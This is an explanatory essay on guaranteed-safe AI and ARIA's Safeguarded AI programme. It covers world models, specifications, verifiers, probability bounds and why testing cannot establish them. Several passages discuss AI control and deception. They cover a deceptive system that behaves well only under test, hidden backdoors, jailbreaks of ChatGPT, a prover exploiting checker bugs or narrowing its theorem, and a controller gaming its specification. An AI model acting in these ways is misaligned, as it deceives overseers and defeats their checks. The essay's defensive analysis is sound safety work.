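# Upper bounds on the probability of harm as the goal of guaranteed-safe AI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

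## What do guaranteed-safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme promise?

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with an upper limit on the probability of causing some specified harm, plus evidence, which other people can check, that the limit holds under stated assumptions. Such limits are common in safety engineering, where the makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to argue that their products meet a risk threshold. AI developers, by contrast, mostly test a model for bad behaviour and release it if they find little enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and argued that testing alone will not establish such a limit.

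That position paper has seventeen authors. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting, and the others include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. In the acknowledgements, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple trace the paper to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where they discovered how similar their existing research agendas were. The paper draws a historical comparison with bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

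Dalrymple was also a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that the British government set up to fund high-risk, high-reward research. Ministers announced its formal establishment in January 2023 (*Research agency supporting high risk, high reward research formally established*), and the explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* mention plans to invest £800 million in such a body. In February 2024 he published the first version of a programme thesis, the document in which an ARIA director argues for a line of funding. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed to show that AI systems can do valuable work under a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA gives the programme's backing as £59 million on its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

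The programme thesis called for a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, where an AI system would beat existing operations on both performance and robustness and full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple's candidates included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks. He organised the work around three objections he expected from sceptics. The first was that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world, so the tooling strand was to build a language in which experts on power grids or epidemics could write models and specifications without being mathematicians. The second was that a system that provably meets its specification could never compete on performance, so the machine-learning strand was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller that had verified bounds and outperformed uncertified rivals. The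 third was that even then nobody would use such a system, so the applications strand was to point to an organisation running one in production.

Dalrymple also hoped the demonstrations would encourage cooperation on advanced AI in general. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a revised version of the thesis from later that year, uses a simple game-theoretic model of "strategic players" who choose whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Whether the commitment is rational depends on how many years it has to last and how much of unconstrained AI's profit the players can still earn in the meantime. Dalrymple put current perceptions at 30 years and 3%, a deadlock in which nobody wants to cooperate, and hoped a successful programme would move them to 13 years and 6%, where cooperation becomes a rational choice. Those figures rest on modelling assumptions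 that he calls plausible, and they are better read as an illustration of the strategy than as a forecast. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, now thinks timely international consensus has become less likely, and the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), turns the programme towards tooling and cybersecurity.

### Three components, on an electricity grid

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match at every moment. If generators supply too little power, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and if it falls far enough, protective equipment cuts off customers or whole regions. Suppose the grid's operator wants to use an AI controller to keep the two balanced. The controller is a neural network that reads the state of the grid every few seconds and adjusts the output of power stations and batteries. Nobody can tell from the network's millions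 of weights whether it will black out a city.

To get a guarantee, the operator first needs a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its environment. Here it would cover the capacity of each line, how fast each power station can change its output, how demand varies with the weather and the hour, how often equipment fails, and the amount of rooftop solar. Given a state of the grid and a command, the model yields the states that may follow and their probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues say it needs only as much detail as the safety question requires. Without a world model, the operator can verify only relations between the controller's inputs and outputs, for instance that a slightly noisy sensor reading never produces a wildly different command. The operator can't verify that a blackout is unlikely, because that depends on how the grid responds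 to the commands.

The next component is the **safety specification**, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable and how probable the others may be. A hypothetical specification for the grid might require that the probability of any district losing power for more than ten minutes during the next day be at most one in ten thousand. People have to choose both limits, since neither can be derived mathematically.

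The **verifier** is the procedure that checks whether the controller meets the specification relative to the world model. In the best case, it produces a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the bound holds and is much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI system can then search for certificates, while a small trusted program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects each candidate. Dalrymple uses the term "gatekeeper" for the whole workflow, which lets an AI system act only if its risk bound has passed verification.

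Because of this division, nobody has to understand the neural network. If the verifier and the world model together establish that the controller meets the specification, the guarantee holds no matter how opaque the controller is or how it was trained. People instead have to trust the world model and the specification, and they have to be able to read both. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be worthwhile because the world model can be far simpler than the controller, just as the rules of chess, which fit on a page, are far simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They also grant that whether interpretable models are easier to get than interpretable policies is an empirical question for each domain.

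The grid is an easy example, though. Its physics is well understood, instruments record the failures operators worry about, and engineers have modelled grids for decades. Dalrymple chose his candidate domains partly for this reason. He looked for problems whose dynamics are known and predictable in principle, and which are difficult mainly because "there's just a lot of moving parts". The position paper also has a much harder example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. So the grid example shows how the three components fit together, but it is weak evidence that anyone could build them for a general-purpose assistant.

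### The 2024 formula

Dalrymple arrives at his formula by way of two tests that developers already use. In an evaluation, or "eval", the evaluator puts a finite set Q of questions to a model, samples its answers, estimates how often they are unsafe, and approves the model if the estimate is at most p%. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can, and the developer ships if they find nothing. Both can reveal a problem. Neither gives much confidence that there is none, because users will write prompts outside Q, and will embed the model in "scaffolding", software that calls it repeatedly in ways that no evaluator tried. What Dalrymple would prefer is this:

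∀C ∈ I, E[the AI system's trajectory in C is unsafe] ≤ p%

- **C** is one set of initial conditions for the environment in which the system will run. For the grid it might fix which power stations are online, how much solar capacity sits on rooftops, and how households respond to a change in price.
- **I** is the family of all the conditions C that count as plausible. Dalrymple takes it to be infinite, so no one could work through it case by case.
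- **∀** means "for every".
- **The trajectory** is the whole course of events once the AI system starts to act in C: states, commands and consequences, where an eval looks at answers.
- **"Is unsafe"** is a test that returns 1 if the trajectory violates the safety criteria and 0 if it does not.
- **E** is the expected value, the average over whatever C leaves to chance, such as the weather or the failure of a transformer. An average of ones and zeros is the frequency of the ones, so this expected value is simply the probability of an unsafe trajectory.
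- **p%** is the risk bound. If the full statement is true, the operator may deploy the system.

Like the criterion for an eval, the criterion for guaranteed-safe AI contains an E and a p%. But its E is an infinite family rather than a finite list, it covers trajectories rather than answers, and it requires a proof rather than an estimate.

Most of the added strength sits in the first symbol. Take a family with only two members. In environment A, home batteries across the country start charging at scattered times. In environment B, a software update has made them all start in the same second. Suppose the controller causes a blackout with probability 0.01% in A and 5% in B, and that the limit is 0.1%. An analyst who gives B a 1% chance of being the real situation computes the average:

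0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.06%

The controller passes when judged by the average, but it fails under Dalrymple's formula because 5% is over the limit and B is in the family. If the country turns out to be in B, an operator who relied on the average is running fifty times the permitted risk. The pass also depended on the analyst's 1% figure, for which there may have been no data. At 2%, the average is about 0.11% and the controller fails.

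A bound that holds in every environment implies a bound on the average, but the reverse is not true. If the probability is at most 0.1% in each of the two environments, every weighted average of the two is also at most 0.1%. The bound for every environment is also more cautious, because a single far-fetched C can rule out a controller that performs well everywhere else. Much therefore depends on who decides what I includes. If I is too narrow, the guarantee means little, and if it is too broad, no controller will pass.

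### Two kinds of uncertainty

The analyst who assigned a 1% chance to B treated her uncertainty as **Bayesian uncertainty**. She did not know which environment was real, but she was willing to assign probabilities to the candidates and average over them. **Knightian uncertainty**, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which no probabilities are available. Handling it here means listing the possibilities and requiring the bound to hold for each one. In the 2024 formula, E handles Bayesian uncertainty and ∀ handles Knightian uncertainty.

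A power grid has plenty of both kinds of uncertainty. Demand at six o'clock on a January evening is uncertain, but operators have decades of records, and a probability distribution is a fair summary of what they know. By contrast, there are too few past cases to estimate the probability that a manufacturer will release an update that synchronises a million batteries, so a figure of 1% would be little more than a guess. Dalrymple wants a modelling language that can represent both kinds in a single mathematical framework, so that a modeller can describe demand with a distribution and the batteries with a set of possibilities that have no probabilities attached. The verifier then has to show that the probability of harm stays under the limit for every possibility in the set, including the worst.

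Dalrymple and colleagues use the same device to model people, who may be the hardest part of any world model. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their world model therefore lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, each of which may itself involve chance, instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier then has to check that the specification holds for all of them. For the grid, the modeller would allow any household reaction to a price spike, from none at all to everyone switching on at once. The model stays simple enough to audit, but the controller has to cope with the whole range, which could mean expensive reserves that it almost never needs.

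Moving an unknown from the ∀ side (worst case) to the E side (average) makes a bound easier to prove but more likely to fail. Where a given unknown belongs is partly a matter of judgement, because no theorem determines it.

### A specification with a number in it: 10⁻⁴

The formula leaves "unsafe" undefined. Dalrymple's thesis also contains a sample specification that fills the gap, and it is the most concrete statement of the promise in the early documents. Lightly rearranged, it reads:

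E over ω ∼ Ω of [∃v: Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController, ω) and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing, ω)] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one way everything unknown might turn out, including the weather, equipment failures and the pattern of demand, drawn at random from the space Ω of possibilities. The world model takes a controller as an input, and the formula compares two runs under the same ω, the first with the AI controller and the second with a controller that does nothing. The symbol ∃v means "there is some person v", and the bracket is true if at least one person comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. The probability of this, over all draws of ω, must be below 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand.

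The second run separates harm that the AI system causes from harm that would have happened anyway. If a storm brings down a line and a patient at home loses power to a ventilator in both runs, the case does not count. It counts if the patient loses power because the controller disconnected that street, and the patient would have kept power had the controller stayed idle. Both runs use the same ω, so they compare outcomes for the same person in the same storm. A comparison of average harm rates could miss harm to one person if the controller also saved another.

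The specification counts occasions on which anybody is harmed, so an accident with one victim weighs the same as a blackout with a million. It doesn't offset harm against rescues, so a controller that saves a hundred people and injures one has still failed in that draw. The formula also contains no period of time, so the world model has to supply one. This matters because a limit of one in ten thousand per day allows far more risk than the same limit over a plant's lifetime. A probability of 10⁻⁴ may or may not be low enough for truly catastrophic harm. Dalrymple offered the specification as an example of what the language should be able to express, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished standard.

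The baseline is hard to choose. If "do nothing" means that no one balances the grid, the system collapses, nearly everybody comes to harm in the second run, and almost nothing the controller does can count against it. A sensible baseline here would be the present human operators. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that makes the choice of baseline explicit. It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and adds a "default" utility that represents what is normal in the context. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one. Under this definition, a controller that stands by while a preventable blackout spreads can cause harm, but under the sample specification it cannot, because the blackout would also have happened if it had done nothing. They present the definition as a starting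 point and call implementing it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Although the programme has changed in other ways, Ammann's example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing.

### Definition 3.1 and the three forms of guarantee

The thesis describes what one programme wanted. The position paper's Definition 3.1 marks out the whole family, and it is looser. A GS AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, subject to three conditions:

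1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

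Condition 3 is the demanding one, because it is hard for any model of a grid, let alone of an economy, to cover "all potential future effects". The definition is looser in allowing a set of world models, or a distribution over them, in place of a single model, and likewise for specifications. One can require the bound to hold for every member of a set, as in the 2024 formula, or average over a distribution. Because averaging is allowed, the approach of the analyst who passed the controller at 0.06% would still count as guaranteed-safe AI.

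The appendix gives a formal version. A policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. Each distribution represents Bayesian uncertainty, and the set represents Knightian uncertainty. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. For the grid, ψ could be the highest blackout probability under any distribution in the model, and the permissible range could be everything below one in ten thousand. The definition does not require ψ to use the highest probability, so whoever writes the specification makes that choice.

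Dalrymple and colleagues then allow the guarantee itself to take three forms.

The most direct guarantee is a formal proof that, relative to the world model, the system will always adhere to the specification, whatever the input. For the grid, this would mean proving that no district loses power in any course of events the model permits.

Alternatively, the guarantee can be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. "Sound" means that the true probability, within the model, is never higher than the stated figure. A bound of 0.01% is correct if the true probability is 0.002%, though a tighter bound would be more informative. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and places both forms at level 9, treating a proof as the special case in which the bound is zero.

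The last form is for cases where nobody can find a certificate or formally define the undesirable behaviour. The verifier estimates an upper bound, and the guarantee is that the estimate converges as computation increases. This guarantee is much weaker, because an estimate from a finite run may be off by an unknown amount. Level 8 on the scale partly addresses this by adding a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite run, and "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" states that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

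In the first version of the thesis, Dalrymple asked for the sound bound. In the revised version, he broadened the machine-learning strand to levels 7 to 9, which allowed estimates that are only asymptotically correct, provided that they come with an adversarial search for the worst case. He said he did this to capture the full scope of the approaches that the programme wanted to explore. He also wrote that it was uncertain whether having AI systems find proofs was feasible, and that the programme would look into the weaker kind of certificate in parallel.

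## Why aim for a bound instead of a proof that harm cannot happen?

A proof that the system never violates its specification would be better than a risk bound, but no such proof is available for an electricity grid, because lines can fail at random. Suppose two lines supply a district, and each has a one in 1,000 probability of failing on a given day, independently of the other. Both fail on the same day with a probability of one in a million, whatever the controller does. A third such line lowers the probability to one in a billion, but not to zero. The claim "no district ever loses power" is therefore false in any accurate world model of the grid, so it can't be proved.

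An engineer who insists on zero could leave multiple failures out of the model, but then the proof wouldn't apply to the real grid. Or she could count only the harm that the controller adds, as Dalrymple's sample specification does. That is fairer, because the controller isn't responsible for harm caused by lightning, but with a limit of zero it forbids nearly all useful action. For example, when the controller moves load from an overheating line to a healthy one, there is a tiny probability that the healthy line fails a minute later and cuts off a street that would have kept its power had the controller done nothing. A single such case violates the specification, so the controller may never move load. A limit of 10⁻⁴ would allow it to do so if such cases are rare enough.

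Asking for a bound doesn't mean giving up proof. "In every environment of the family, the probability of a blackout is at most 0.01%" is a mathematical statement about the world model, and a proof of it has to be as strict as any other. The 0.01% belongs to the content of the theorem and has nothing to do with the probability that the proof contains a mistake. And since an absolute proof is just the case p = 0, people who ask for bounds can still ask for "never" wherever that is attainable. (Strictly speaking, p = 0 still allows events that are possible but have probability zero, such as a dart landing on one exact point. This rarely matters in practice.)

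### What a number is good for

If people try to prove that a system can't cause harm and fail, they still don't know how dangerous it is. A bound on the probability of harm gives the people who decide about deployment something to weigh. Dalrymple planned a "sociotechnical gate", at which groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risk and then decide on each deployment, using the verified bounds to check that expected benefits exceed expected risks. Suppose a controller saves £50 million a year in fuel, and a verifier has shown that the probability of it causing a city-wide blackout is at most one in 10,000 per year. If such a blackout costs at most £1 billion, the expected loss is at most £100,000 a year, far less than the fuel savings.

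This sum needs a ceiling on the damage, though, and the sample specification has none. The sum also treats a small certain loss and an unlikely catastrophe as interchangeable if their averages match, which many people would reject. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which help with both problems. Society sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, so a regulator might tolerate a street losing power every month but a city losing it only once in a thousand years. They add that in industries that assess safety this way, developers have to state every assumption behind their numbers, and the regulator and the public can challenge any they find unacceptable.

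Safety engineers made a similar move decades ago. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, describes the approach behind IEC 61508, an international standard for programmable electronics that dates from the late 1990s. Engineers quantify the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable, which was a new idea at the time. The prevailing method had been to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, which had a reputation for being endless. ARIA compares the guarantees it wants for AI with those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation, where regulators work with numerical targets. These industries offer ample precedent for setting such targets, but much less for proving that a system meets them. Their engineers rely on failure records, tests and analysis, and rarely have anything like a machine-checked proof that a whole plant or aircraft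 meets its target.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger demand

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, ask for much more than a bound, although both also signed the 2024 position paper. Whereas the grid example starts from the weather, they start from an adversary, either an AI system that outsmarts people or a person who controls one. Such an adversary will look for every flaw, so even flaws that are hard to find matter. In a talk later that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that by "provable" he meant "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics", rather than proof in the sense of persuading a judge.

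In Tegmark and Omohundro's design, the software would be proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis in which each program comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. The hardware would run only programs whose proofs pass a check. Under "provable contracts", secure hardware would check an action against formal rules before a physical device carries it out. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, for instance by fixing a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most deployed programs will not be neural networks, a prediction they call controversial. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify.

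They give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise its DNA and spreads it with drones. Their scheme would block every stage of the plot. The design software would not release a design without a proof that it is safe for humans, the chips in the data centre would not run uncertified programs, the DNA synthesiser would not start, and the drones would not take off. They would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. As an example of weak security, they note that for fifteen years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000".

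Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Every computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, they argue, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

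The argument is sound for a closed machine, since one could in principle go through all its states. It applies poorly to a power grid or a city, where the axioms are somebody's description of the physical environment. If that description leaves something open, the lack of a proof only shows that *some* world that fits the description contains a violation, and ours may not be that world. Where chance is involved, the violation may also be impossible for an adversary to exploit. An attacker can trigger a software bug at will, but cannot make lightning strike two power lines on the same afternoon.

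Adversaries are still a good reason to distrust a careless bound. Suppose one input in a billion unlocks a machine. An analyst who treats inputs as random will report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but an attacker who knows the input will get in every time. The 2024 formula can account for this if the modeller puts the attacker's behaviour under the ∀ rather than the E.

Some people doubt that the stronger programme is possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues are not very worried about this, because current theories seem to be accurate in the conditions where today's AI systems operate, and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They see a different gap, because even a perfect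 model of physics doesn't settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans. That also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to infer from data.

Parts of the stronger programme also aim for bounds, so the two programmes differ less than their slogans suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro list among their open problems the verification of probabilistic programs, including proofs that undesirable outcomes have "probabilities below specified limits". They also concede that an adversary who expends enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, so they want designs that are provably safe against *specified* levels of attack.

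### Where "never" is the better target

Under the 2024 formula, a bound on the probability of harm is weaker than an absolute proof only if chance still affects the outcome once C is fixed. Suppose a program is deterministic and each C fixes everything that reaches it from outside, including every keystroke. In each C, the program then either leaks the password or doesn't, so the expected value is 1 or 0. A bound of 10⁻⁴ in every C, or any other bound below 100%, therefore forces the value to be 0 in every C, which is the same requirement as an absolute proof.

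Much discrete software and hardware logic is like this. If an AI system translates a program from one language into another, the specification can require that the two programs always behave identically. People have already proved properties of whole operating-system kernels such as seL4, though Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan". Dalrymple and colleagues consider several of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples attainable early, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. The programme's shift towards cybersecurity under Ammann has brought it closer to this kind of system, though its scope still includes probabilistic systems.

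Chance affects even access control. An attacker who guesses a random 128-bit key has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of being right on the first try. If the specification counts a guessed key as a valid credential, "no access without valid credentials" is provable, but an attacker who guesses correctly still gets in. If it doesn't, the most anyone can prove is a bound on the probability of unauthorised access. Cryptographers, whose style of proof Tegmark and Omohundro hold up as the model, usually prove that an attacker's chance of success is negligible, which is a bound. Hardware is a more practical worry. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems, whose proofs covered only the logic, by interfering with the physical properties of the machines running them.

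A manufacturer of synthetic DNA can aim to prove that its control software never releases an order that isn't on a list of approved sequences, because an order is either on the list or not. But whether a new sequence could hurt anybody is a question of biology, and there Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the AI system verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Absolute claims about epidemics, road traffic and markets are nearly always false or too restrictive to be useful, because biology, weather or human choices matter throughout.

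One system can need both kinds of proof. For the grid, a verifier might prove that the controller never sends a power station a command outside its permitted range, then use that result to help prove that blackouts are rare.

### Why not just test?

A cheaper idea is to run the system many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁴, a tester needs so many trials that a system with p = 10⁻⁴ would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

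(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 30,000

A handy approximation is n ≈ 3/p. If one failure turns up along the way, the tester needs about 47,000 trials instead.

It is easy to collect 30,000 short answers from a chatbot. For the grid, the hypothetical limit of one in ten thousand applied to a whole day, so 30,000 trials would take 82 years of operation without a violation. Some safety-critical systems have to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and showing this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years, and a change to the software would call the earlier evidence into question.

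A simulator can speed up testing, but it is itself a world model, so the results are only as good as the simulator. Testing in a simulator also loses the main advantage that testing has over proof, which is contact with the real environment.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this case for flight-critical levels of reliability. They concluded that statistical methods can't quantify the reliability of life-critical software because doing so would require far too much testing. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, would still require too much testing.

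If failures are independent, redundancy can establish a very low failure rate without anyone having to observe enough runs to measure it. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails once in 10⁴ runs. Multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in 10⁸ runs. But if the versions share just 1% of their failures, they fail together about once in 10⁶ runs, a hundred times as often. In an earlier version of the paper, Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can confirm independence at such low rates, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the same multiplication when they recommend fault trees, diagrams from which engineers calculate how component failures combine. They state independence as a condition, but engineers who use fault trees still have to show that it holds.

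Littlewood and Strigini recalled in 2011 that requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The paper considered testing, structural models and informal arguments from good engineering practice. It found that combining all this evidence raises the level of reliability that people can validate, but not far enough.

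Their verdict is also a difficulty for proponents of proved bounds. Unlike testing, a proof can derive the probability of a rare event from those of more common ones, such as the probability of a triple line failure from the records of single failures. But the failure rates in the world model still come from data, and the derivation assumes that the failures are independent, which no proof checker can test.

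The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble actual use, which is doubtful for AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (Confidence in that limit is only about 63%; at 95% confidence, the limit is three failures per million miles.) Even this conclusion may stop being true once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

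Language models are worse in this respect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens, even without a scaffold around the model. Dalrymple objects that any eval leaves almost all of this unchecked. Red-teamers choose their prompts more cleverly, but they are few and their work doesn't scale. Dalrymple and colleagues write that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They add two cases in which more tests of the same kind may not help: a backdoor planted so that it is cryptographically hard to detect, and a deceptive system that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. They still want testing as part of a portfolio of methods, with evals and red-teaming as the cheaper part that is available now.

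### Does the word "guarantee" promise too much?

Critics of the agenda have objected that "guarantee" oversells a conditional probability. Press coverage gives them some support. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) described the standard as "a probabilistic guarantee that no harm will result from a particular action", but the bound shows only that harm will be rare if the world model is right. Defenders answer that the position paper never required a failure rate of zero and accepts a range of guarantees, down to estimates that merely converge. They read the paper correctly, but their answer doesn't fully justify the word, because the wider the range of things that count as a guarantee, the less a customer learns from hearing that a system has one.

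The same critics argue that a loose bound is useless against the threats people care about most. A DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen in 1% of its orders would, at a thousand orders a day, make ten of them daily. They conclude that the exciting results all need certainty or something very close to it. But the example shows only that the bound has to be tight. At 10⁻⁹ per order, the same machine would make a dangerous pathogen about once in 2,700 years, and a regulator could reasonably accept or reject that risk.

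The critics have another objection that is harder to answer. They suspect that a 50% bound on the probability of something like an AI system escaping human control would take nearly as much modelling as a bound close to zero. That seems plausible, because even the weak bound requires a model that covers all the main ways the system might escape, and building that model is probably most of the work. If nobody can build it, then aiming for a bound instead of a proof that harm cannot happen hardly makes the task easier.

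## What would a gatekeeper have to check before deployment?

The workflow that Dalrymple laid out in 2024 also starts with building the model. AI systems and human experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. Engineers then train a controller in a form suited to verification, an AI system searches for a certificate, and the proof checker accepts or rejects it. Finally, people decide whether to deploy. Mistakes at some of these steps stop the process and cause a harmless delay, but mistakes at others let it continue and produce a false bound.

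### Writing the model and the specification

Dalrymple would start with several copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and fine-tune each copy for a different job. One discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and drafts the specification. Others draft parts of the world model by talking to scientists, reading papers or analysing measurements. For the grid, one copy could extract line capacities from spreadsheets and technical drawings, and another could use old measurements to estimate how fast a gas-fired station can change its output. Each copy proposes its changes as "patches" in a version control system, the kind of tool programmers use to track who changed what.

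The final bound holds on the real grid only if the grid behaves in a way the model allows, with failure rates no higher than the model assumes. At this stage the operator is relying on its own records and instruments. Suppose a spreadsheet gives a line's capacity as 1,100 megawatts when it is really 110. In the model, the controller can safely send 500 megawatts down that line, and a verifier can prove it. On the real grid, protective equipment would disconnect the line. An engineer might catch the mistake by comparing the model with past operation, but only if the line once carried enough load to trip.

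### The human audit

Dalrymple wants people to review every patch, because the audited models serve as the "root of trust" for certification. In his workflow diagram, he also limits the AI systems that draft models to roughly human level, while the one that searches for proofs may be far beyond it. He doesn't explain why, but presumably reviewers are more likely to catch the mistakes and tricks of a system that is no cleverer than they are.

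An auditor can catch the capacity error just by checking the source. Specifications are harder to audit because the problem is often something they leave out. The hypothetical specification for the grid counts only power cuts of more than ten minutes. A controller that is short of power could cut off each district for nine minutes, restore it briefly, and cut it off again. This would meet the specification even if lifts stopped and medical equipment failed. The specification also omits voltage surges that damage appliances without causing a blackout.

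Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law. A measurable proxy may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. The stronger the optimiser, the more accurate the specification has to be. They also require that a specification can be completely satisfied, at least in theory, so that the pressure to optimise for it stops at some point. That helps less on the grid, because the controller also tries to save fuel, and nine-minute cuts save a lot of it. No later check would reveal the omission, so the operator would probably learn of it from customer complaints.

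Ammann wrote in May 2026 that as proof search gets easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the grid, such a tool might simulate a day of nine-minute power cuts so that people can judge whether it is acceptable. She hopes a small human team could then reliably audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents.

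The thesis presents this as a research aim and gives no figures for how many errors human auditors catch. Suppose AI systems submit 5,000 patches, one in a hundred contains a serious error, and the auditors catch 95% of those errors. Two or three serious errors will remain in the model on average, and a bound of one in ten thousand relative to that model may be worth very little. The workflow therefore requires reliable auditing, which should not be assumed to work already.

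### Training a controller that can pass

Engineers then train the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves through trial and error, guided by rewards. Dalrymple would use the verifier during training to find situations in which the controller violates the specification, such as a cold evening with two stations out of service, and add them to the training examples. Engineers can also prune the network or distil it into a smaller one to make it easier to verify.

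Nobody has to trust the training, because the verifier checks only the finished network. If training fails, the controller either gets no certificate or is so cautious that it burns more fuel than the human operators do. But the weights have to stay fixed after verification. If engineers train the controller for another week on new demand data, the old certificate doesn't cover the new weights.

### Who may search, and who may define

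The next step is to search for a certificate. People can leave this to an untrusted AI system because a faulty certificate wastes only some computing time. They do have to trust the proof checker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker for formal proofs can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code.

A bug in those lines would be serious because a powerful search could exploit it, accidentally or deliberately, and nothing would look wrong afterwards. Dalrymple therefore wants the checker itself to be formally verified. Keeping it small may be difficult, since each extra feature adds code to verify. He hoped to unify many kinds of certificate in a single language, and Ammann wants checking to be fast and parallel, possibly on the same machines as the language model that writes the proofs. She still asks that the checker stay "small and trusted".

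A proof checker is not enough if the AI system may also decide what to prove. The 2024 formula begins "for every C in I", so if I is empty, the statement is true of any controller, because there is no environment in which it could fail. The AI system could also leave out a single inconvenient environment, which would be harder to notice. The controller that failed because of the synchronised home batteries would pass if environment B were removed from the family. The proof checker would correctly accept both proofs, since both theorems are true, but it can't check whether a theorem describes the real grid. AI systems may therefore propose definitions and assumptions, but people have to decide whether to adopt them.

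The character of the AI systems still matters under this division of labour. A system that drafts thousands of patches has thousands of chances to get a misleading one past the auditors. Ammann concedes that how much the programme can use AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. As a further precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the prover interact only with a theorem-proving program and training it only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knows little about the outside world.

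When the search finds no proof, the controller may be unsafe, or it may be safe in a way that is hard to prove. The gatekeeper has to refuse deployment in either case. Dalrymple wanted the software to return counterexamples or informative error messages for invalid proofs, which would help engineers tell the two cases apart.

### Is the running controller the one in the proof?

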